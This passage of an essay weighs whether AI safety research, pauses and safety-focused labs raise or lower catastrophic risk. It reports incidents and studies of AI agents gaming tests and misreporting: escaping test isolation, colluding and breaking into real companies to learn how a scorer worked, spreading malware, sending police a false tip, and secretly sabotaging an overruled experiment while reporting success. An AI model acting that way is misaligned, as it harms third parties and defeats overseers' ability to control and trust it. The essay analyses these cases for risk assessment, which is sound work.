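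Losing even a few days could matter. Suppose that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by one percentage point. Each extra day then saves about 220,000 lives in expectation, so losing three days means about 660,000 more expected deaths, and losing four weeks means about 6 million. To offset this, RLHF research would need to have lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.008 percentage points in the first case and 0.08 in the second. It may well have done so, but nobody has measured either effect.

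One commenter argued that RLHF research couldn't have helped, because if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but the commenter's point still means he can't dismiss the acceleration as inevitable and also take credit for everything good about RLHF.

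### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked beyond RLHF for overlap between safety and capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score, based on twelve benchmarks (standard tests) of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

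| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
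| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests, is 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability. This allows "safetywashing", their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

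These correlations show that a researcher who raises a model's TruthfulQA score may only have made the model smarter. They don't show that safety research has sped up AI, because they compare finished models and don't measure who improved them or how quickly. If companies would have raised these scores anyway by building larger models, some of the safety work was wasted rather than harmful. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may have changed since. Ren and colleagues think that some benchmarks that now track general ability may have measured something separate in earlier models.

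More capable models were more sycophantic and scored higher on weapons knowledge. These negative correlations between capability and safety support safety work, because greater capability alone won't solve those problems.

### Stories about dangerous AI

Language models learn from text, some of which describes AI systems that lie to their makers or seize power. A model might learn from these descriptions how AI systems are expected to behave, and then behave that way when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, people who warn about dangerous AI are writing some of the text that causes it.

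In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The first model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most of the text about AI with a filter that flagged about 9 per cent of the main training data. The third and fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The third model's documents showed an AI choosing a harmful action, and the fourth's showed it choosing a good one.

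The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with one harmful option and one acceptable option. In one, an AI has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The rest tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful:

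| Training text | Situations the documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which raised the harmful share only from 45 to 51 per cent and made no difference in new situations. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful option half the time, so neither figure suggests much of a preference. Removing text about AI lowered the harmful share considerably, but the filter removed news and fiction about evil computers as well as safety research, so we can't tell from the experiment how much safety researchers contributed.

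Companies also train their models further before releasing them. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same additional training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model first trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The model that had read about harmful AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they instead added the documents about harmful AI late in the initial training, they found a lasting increase in harmful answers.

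The models were far smaller than the ones leading companies sell, and they only chose between written options, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and Tice and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to repeat the runs and see how much the results vary by chance.

Even if the effect is real, silence isn't the best remedy, because adding good examples worked better than deleting text about AI. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and writing them requires understanding how AI might misbehave. Tice and colleagues do think it may be wise to filter out some text, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when they are watching.

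### Tests that do damage

Before physicists turned on the collider at Brookhaven, they checked whether the experiment could cause a disaster. Some AI tests now need a similar check, because a tester has to ask a model to try something dangerous to find out whether it can do it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, taking many actions in a row without a person directing each step. They had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data.

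OpenAI let outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some details may be wrong, because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the records.

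Many of the agents were trying to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. The agents had found a way to work out the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had done it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

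Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. One model kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. A third, newer model stopped when it realized that its target was real.

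Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran a million similar tests without changing anything should expect more than 40 break-ins.

More incidents came to light later. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic also found that its agents had tried to break into or interfere with American government sites. Some of these agents were doing ordinary tasks. One had been told to practise on random web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police flagged the tip as spam.

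These incidents harmed people who hadn't agreed to take part in any test. But cancelling the tests wouldn't have removed the underlying problem, because OpenAI's agents had already found unauthorized ways to communicate and to reach the internet during training in May. Without the July tests, the company might have learned less about these abilities before other developers' models acquired them.

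But the way OpenAI ran the tests made an attack more likely. It gave the agents seemingly impossible tasks and fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

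Whether a dangerous test is worth running depends on both the chance that the AI escapes and the harm it could then do. Suppose a test has a 1 in 100 chance of an escape that would do 100 units of harm, and the knowledge gained is worth half a unit. The expected harm is 1 unit, so the test has a net value of −0.5. If better precautions cut the chance of escape to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to 0.01 and the net value rises to 0.49. But if an escape could do a million units of harm, the expected harm would be 100 units even with those precautions, and nobody should run the test.

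Some precautions also make a test less informative. Testing a model with all its usual safeguards on may not show what it could do without them. Isolation and outside monitoring are better in this respect because they don't change the model. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all tests that involve tools, and Anthropic has moved some tests offline and dropped others.

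The attack on Hugging Face did produce a useful warning. One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) says that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. But only part of the warning's value counts in favour of the tests as OpenAI ran them, since a better-contained test could have revealed many of the same abilities without an attack on a real company.

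### Safeguards that make people careless

A partial safeguard can remove the faults that people notice and leave more serious ones in place. If developers then conclude the system is safe, they may give it more power or watch it less closely. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of an accident in each use of a system, but also leads the developer to allow three times as much use. The expected number of accidents rises by half.

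There is little direct evidence for this. OpenAI had tested and approved the isolated environment from which its agents escaped. In early July, after the agents caused an outage, the company rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. The managers who handled the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. This may have been false confidence or poor communication between teams. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been more careful if it had trusted the environment less.

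Good test results could also mislead people. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which one of Anthropic's models used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models behaved better, but disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, as Häggström feared, the result is weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. In Anthropic's own three incidents, only its newest model stopped, but the company says it would need more testing to conclude that newer models respond better.

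Christiano considers the charge that RLHF creates a "false sense of security" by hiding a model's faults. He replies that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that without RLHF, developers would mostly have used cruder fixes instead of looking for deeper ones. The second reply seems right for faults that embarrass a company, because the company will want to fix them somehow. It is less reassuring when a company is delaying a release until its model seems safe, because a superficial fix could bring the release forward.

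To measure false confidence, researchers would have to find out how a safeguard changes developers' decisions. They could, for example, describe the same model to two groups of developers, tell only one group that the model had passed a safety test, and compare how much access each group would give it. None of the incidents above provides such a comparison.

### Stopping the work or changing it

The four mechanisms differ in how much anyone has measured:

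| Mechanism | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods speed up AI | Many safety scores rise with general capability | How much sooner powerful AI arrives, and how much risk that adds |
| Writing about dangerous AI shapes models | Training text changes small models' answers | How it affects large models' actions, and how much safety research contributes |
| Tests do damage | Agents under test have broken into real organizations | Whether a test could cause a global catastrophe |
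| Safeguards make people careless | Almost nothing | Whether safeguards lead developers to take more risks |

Stronger evidence that safety work can cause a particular harm doesn't make that harm a better reason to stop the work. The harm from testing is the best documented, but testers can prevent much of it and still learn what they want to know. Developers can likewise change their models' training data without asking researchers to stop writing. If a safeguard creates false confidence, the obvious response is to keep it and report which faults it doesn't fix.

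Speeding up AI is harder to avoid, because the same improvement can make a model both safer and easier to sell. This is a reason to turn down some projects, especially those whose main result is a more helpful product. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely a new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and that they work on problems that will persist as models improve. A donor who took this advice might fund research on jailbreaks or sycophancy instead of another attempt to raise TruthfulQA scores.

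## Can slowing AI, or racing to build it safely, raise the risk?

AI safety work includes policy as well as research. Some of its supporters want to slow AI down, some want careful companies to build it first, and others want governments to limit who may build it. Critics say each of these strategies could make a catastrophe more likely.

### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gives a well-known argument for putting safety before speed. He starts with a reason to hurry. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But extinction would lose every potential life there. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so raising the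 chance of ever settling the stars by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

This argument counts people who may never exist. Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about people alive today would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age, and so would care more about speed. Over twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he applied this reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing.

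In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability p of killing everybody, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, it would be 33 per cent.

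The choice isn't just between now and never, however, so Bostrom adds time to the model. Each year of safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion, while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. His equations imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as

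p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the right-hand side is about 19 per cent. The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* follow from this. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, the model's best launch date still carries a chance of about 19 per cent that everybody will die.

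The model makes waiting look worse than it is because it overstates how many people will die in the first few years. At its death rate of 1 in 40, 200 million of the 8 billion people now alive would die in the first year, but the actual figure is only about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. A rate of 1 in 40 does give the right average life expectancy, but most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades. With the actual death rate, the limit falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, and someone facing a 20 per cent risk should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months.

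Häggström's objection in *Full speed ahead!* is more basic. The model leaves out many people's concern for future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't call the model's moral view correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it also means nobody should treat the result as a recommendation.

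### Disasters that AI might prevent

Delaying AI could itself raise the risk of extinction. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. While people wait for safer AI, they have to survive without that help, as in Leben's rival scenario.

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if somebody launches it now, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that everything else has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction in any year before the launch, and that a successful launch would end those dangers. The comparison is then roughly as follows:

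| Risk from launching AI now | Risk that a year's research removes | Risk that a year's delay adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 percentage point | 0.1 points | Wait |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | About equal |
| 0.5% | 0.05 points | 0.1 points | Launch |

Whether to wait depends as much on the pace of research as on the size of the risk. If a year's work removed only a hundredth of the risk, waiting and launching would be about equally good at a risk of 10 per cent.

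Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compares the same two kinds of risk. He was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also notes that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer might refuse to launch a system with a 50 per cent chance of killing everybody, but launch it once better techniques had cut the chance to 20 per cent. The techniques would then have raised the overall risk from zero to 20 per cent.

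The amount of risk a delay adds is very uncertain. The risk from asteroids is negligible, at one in a billion a year, so the argument depends on dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, for which nobody has as good an estimate. Those dangers may also grow during the wait, because AI short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons. But people can prepare for pandemics without a superintelligence, and reducing any of these risks makes waiting safer.

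### How a pause could backfire

In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Belrose (2023) replied in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, and gave three reasons.

The first is that researchers learn to make AI safe by repeatedly testing real models and correcting their faults. A pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought was already about as well aligned as it could be. She compares this with the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theories that she thinks did little good and may have misled people.

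The break-ins of July 2026 count both for and against Belrose's argument. Nobody could have studied agents like the ones involved in 2023, so a pause then would have delayed the discovery of what they do, though it would also have delayed the agents themselves. But today's models clearly have many faults left to study, so researchers would have much more to do during a pause now than she expected in 2023.

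Her second reason is that chips would keep improving. Most proposals would stop companies from training better models but wouldn't stop anyone from making better hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Companies could use all this extra computing power at once when the pause ended, and AI might improve faster than researchers could test it. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps like this. When progress is gradual, people can use well-tested systems to help check slightly more capable ones.

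The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. Six months of progress at the same rate gives only about 15 per cent more computing power per dollar. Without a pause, companies would have had the same chips and used them sooner, so the extra danger comes entirely from the suddenness of the jump. A long pause might even slow chip development, because AI companies would have less reason to buy chips.

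Belrose's third reason is that some companies would carry on in secret, the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, and those countries would try to take the lead. Her critics' disagreement with her on this point is mostly about politics. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wants large training runs paused through an agreement between countries and international corporations. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Belrose's essay says the crux is whether other countries will join. Another critic described a national pause as a stop-gap until stronger international rules were ready. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap doesn't ensure that the international rules will follow, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than none if they didn't.

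She wouldn't support a worldwide pause either, because she thinks a government strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny. But her two objections can't both fully apply to the same pause. If enforcement is weak, the work moves elsewhere, and if it is strong enough to prevent that, tyranny becomes the greater worry. Every level of enforcement might be bad enough to make a pause harmful, but to show that, she would need to compare those harms with the risk that a pause removes.

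In *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about international agreement and thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. If progress is gradual, politicians will be able to see what existing systems can already do, whereas people who doubt such an agreement assume that the danger will remain abstract. This would help supporters of a late pause more than supporters of an immediate one.

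Bostrom also prefers a late pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a dangerously capable system to study but haven't yet released it widely. In one of his scenarios, the risk then falls by 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year for the next five years. If the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 per cent. These rates are assumptions, and nobody can measure them before such a system exists. If research on the finished system went slowly, the case for hurrying to build it would be much weaker.

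Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause later, when it would be more useful. An exemption for national security might move AI development to the military, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He covers the possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research, in a few lines. But the number of bad scenarios doesn't show how likely they are, just as Alexander's list of alien motives doesn't show how dangerous the starship is. Some of the fourteen also can't happen together. For example, governments can't both ignore calls for a pause and turn the pause into a permanent ban.

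### The pauses of 2026

The risk of backfire also depends on who decides to pause. Bostrom compares international bans and government moratoriums with a pause by the leading company, which would use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it may not last long, since he estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead.

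OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organizations' computers. These pauses most resemble Bostrom's third kind. They show that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily despite the competition, but they are a poor test of Belrose's predictions because they have been so short. They followed the incidents that came to light in July, so none had lasted three months by early October. At the rate Belrose uses, hardware progress over three months increases computing power per dollar by only about 7 per cent, too little to test her fear of a sudden jump.

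It is also hard to tell whether the pauses helped less careful developers. That would require evidence that customers, investors or researchers moved to rivals because of a pause, and that those rivals took fewer precautions. Calls in the same year for the whole industry to pace its development would reduce this risk if they succeeded, since no company would have to slow down alone. They would then be a better test of whether competitors can cooperate.

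OpenAI's restart after the outage in early July, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, shows that stopping isn't enough. Bostrom assumes in his model that risk falls during a pause because researchers learn about the system and correct its faults. If they restart before they have found the fault, the delay may not make anything safer.

### Companies founded to build AI safely

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without having to make money for investors. In its 2018 charter, it worried about a race that left no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing and help if another project with similar values and a concern for safety came close to building human-level AI first. A group of former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 to build reliable AI systems and study how to make them safe.

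Critics say that these companies helped to start the race they were worried about. Each company hired leading researchers, raised money and released products that its rivals then tried to beat. Christiano guesses that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT alone brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. Häggström writes that Amodei, as head of Anthropic, has more influence over the race than almost anyone. He praises Amodei for speaking openly about the dangers, but objects that Amodei treats pushing ahead as the only option and might launch a superintelligence without asking the rest of humanity. Häggström also suspects him of seeking glory. That is speculation, and Amodei's motives matter little here because a well-meaning company can still speed up a race.

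Anthropic's defence is that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better for companies that care about safety to be among the leaders than to leave the field to others. A leading company can study the most capable models, show that precautions are practical, and have more say over laws and industry standards.

This defence can be right even if the company does speed up the race. Suppose that without the careful company, some other developer would build the first superintelligence with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the careful company enters, it has a 30 per cent chance of getting there first, and its system would have only a 10 per cent risk. The overall risk falls from 20 per cent to

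0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

But the extra competition gives everyone less time to prepare. If that adds two percentage points to the risk from every developer, the total is 19 per cent and the careful company has still helped. At three points the two effects cancel out, and at four the total is 21 per cent and the company has increased the risk.

Nobody has measured either effect. The company's own view of them deserves some suspicion, because every founder can claim to be more careful than competitors, and each new company gives the next founder another competitor to worry about. Outsiders can check part of the claim, for example by looking at whether rivals copy a company's precautions and whether the company delays a product when its tests go badly.

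The stakes would rise if AI systems began to improve themselves. Ord notes that when progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If progress suddenly accelerated, the first company to reach that point could end up effectively many years ahead, so every company would feel more pressure to get there first. A careful company would then gain more by winning, but its rivals would also have more reason to cut corners.

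### Restricting who may build AI

If a race is dangerous, governments could try to reduce the number of competitors by requiring licences to build powerful models, restricting chip exports, or banning "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call such policies nonproliferation, a term also used for nuclear weapons, and argue that most of them would make AI more dangerous in the long run.

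Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many organizations already know how to build capable models, and that falling costs will let more of them do so. Governments would therefore need ever harsher measures to enforce restrictions. The restrictions would also concentrate the market in a few companies. If thousands of products relied on the same model, a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' own researchers could study the best models closely. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

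Whether having more developers is safer depends on the danger. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance per year of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw. If everybody relies on one developer, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that everybody is affected at once. With ten independent developers, it is practically impossible that all ten release flawed models in the same year, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Ten developers are safer if each flaw affects only one company's customers and society can cope with the damage. If a single flaw could release an AI that nobody can control, ten developers are about eight times as dangerous as one.

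Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions might help to contain a superintelligence, and that encouraging open models risks releasing one. They still favour resilience because they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They expect an AI that misbehaves to fail in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with more power. The attack on Hugging Face supports this expectation only in part. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test, before anyone had given them an important job, but they still broke into another company.

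They also recommend policies that would do no harm if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. But restricting AI would do harm if they are right about superintelligence, and so would promoting open models if they are wrong. They want governments to pursue openness cautiously and be ready to change course. That is difficult with open models, because a government can't recall copies people have already made the way it can repeal a licensing law.

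Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a different reply, from the journalist Derek Thompson, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Thompson agrees with them that AI has so far affected jobs slowly, like earlier technologies. But he thinks AI is abnormal in that models develop dangerous abilities even their makers don't foresee, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens similarly thinks Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market, but that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology.

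Kapoor and Narayanan answer that controls on nuclear weapons worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Rivals can match the best models within months. They grant that restricting access may help briefly, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used them to fix their software, but otherwise the restriction would only postpone the attacks.

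The two sides can agree on some precautions without settling how dangerous superintelligence is. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. This would make it harder to build a biological weapon, with or without help from an AI, and it doesn't require anyone to slow AI down or decide who may build it.

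## Does the evidence favour one side?

Opposite possibilities cancel only if the evidence for them is balanced, and it could be unbalanced in two ways. It might show that AI is more likely to wipe out humanity than to save it from some other disaster (Leben's rival scenario). Or it might show that safety work is more likely to lower the risk from AI than to raise it.

Evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't show that a particular safety project would reduce the danger. Doctors who used to bleed patients with fevers were right that a fever could kill, but bleeding often made the patient weaker. Even if we knew that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everybody, we still wouldn't know whether a particular project would lower that figure to 29 per cent or raise it to 31. The size of the risk matters mainly because it limits how much risk any project can remove.

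### Updating from even odds

Suppose a project is as likely to help as to backfire, so the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule says how new evidence should change them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the work helps ÷ chance of the evidence if it backfires)

Suppose a safety project is worth 10 units if it helps and −10 if it backfires, and the two outcomes are equally likely, so its expected value is zero. Researchers then run a trial and get a result that had a 60 per cent chance of occurring if the work helps and a 20 per cent chance if it backfires. The result is three times as likely if the work helps, so the odds move from even to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent against 25. The project's expected value is now 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 units.

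| How many times likelier the evidence is if the work helps | Chance that the work helps | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 52% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 8 |

A favourable report changes nothing if people would have written it anyway. If a company would announce success nine times out of ten whether or not its method worked, its announcement leaves even odds unchanged. If a trial is three times as likely to succeed when the work helps, one success moves even odds to 3 to 1, and a second success in an independent trial moves them to 9 to 1. A second article about the first trial adds no evidence, so the odds stay at 3 to 1.

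### Warnings from the people who build it

Many people who build AI say that it might kill everyone on the planet. Brennan points out that people who work on electric aeroplanes, sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines would be baffled if asked whether their technology was going to do that.

Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, so a warning from the developers deserves more weight than one from a competitor. But some developers would probably give the warning even if AI were safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that a main reason people become AI researchers is that they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then keep reinforcing this belief. They add that in the AI safety community, giving a high estimate of the chance of doom seems to have become a way to show commitment.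 A warning can also promote a product by making it sound powerful.

Suppose developers would issue such warnings 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 45 per cent of the time if it weren't. The warnings are then twice as likely if the danger is real. Someone who started with a 1 per cent estimate that the danger is real should move to about 2 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent should move to about 67 per cent. Both estimates should rise, but they don't get closer together.

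Developers also promise cures and prosperity. Humanity could survive without either, so these promises do little to support the rival scenario in which people die out for lack of AI.

### Misbehaviour in tests and in the world

Some of the evidence comes from tests of AI models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in fictional workplaces and looked for bad behaviour. In one story, the agent is the main researcher on a project at an AI company, and the project leader has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove parts of a model connected with introspection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that everything had gone well. It confessed only when the project leader asked direct questions.

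Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something covert in 1 of 20, and the other ten models did nothing covert in a combined 200 runs. The models interfered openly without permission much more often. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these figures, because they went looking for failures and adjusted the story with particular models in mind. The samples are also small, so a model that sabotaged nothing in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16 per cent.

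In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the sabotage. But it makes it harder to predict what the model would do in a real laboratory. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence of behaviour outside tests, because the agents attacked real organizations.

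None of this is evidence that humanity will die out because nobody built a superintelligence. But an AI sabotaging its employer's research is some evidence that AI will one day do something catastrophic, so the evidence does favour one side on the first question.

How far it does so is another matter, because sabotaging an experiment is a long way from killing everyone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that extinction requires three things:

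- People build a sufficiently powerful system (30 per cent).
- The system has goals that conflict with ours, given that they build it (50 per cent).
- Nobody manages to stop it, given the first two (10 per cent).

The total risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.5 per cent. If reports of sabotage and blackmail raise the second figure from 50 to 90 per cent, the total becomes 2.7 per cent. Even certainty about the second step would raise it only to 3 per cent. A larger increase would require evidence about how powerful the systems will become and how well people will be able to control them. The 2026 break-ins provide a little evidence about control, since the agents got past safeguards their developers had trusted.

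### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using figures like these in policy at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a theory that people trust. Asteroid researchers do both. They estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There are no past events similar to extinction by AI and no reliable theory of it, so forecasters are left with personal judgments, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

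Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another. These are their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

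Few of the participants changed their minds, which suggests that they had little evidence to offer one another.

We also can't easily use past forecasts to find out whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure that the other would score better. The number is so large partly because most events in the example aren't rare, and the two forecasters agree on those. A test made up of rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the 1 per cent figure were right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of that. But we can't run this test for extinction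 by AI, because nobody has 300 questions that resemble it.

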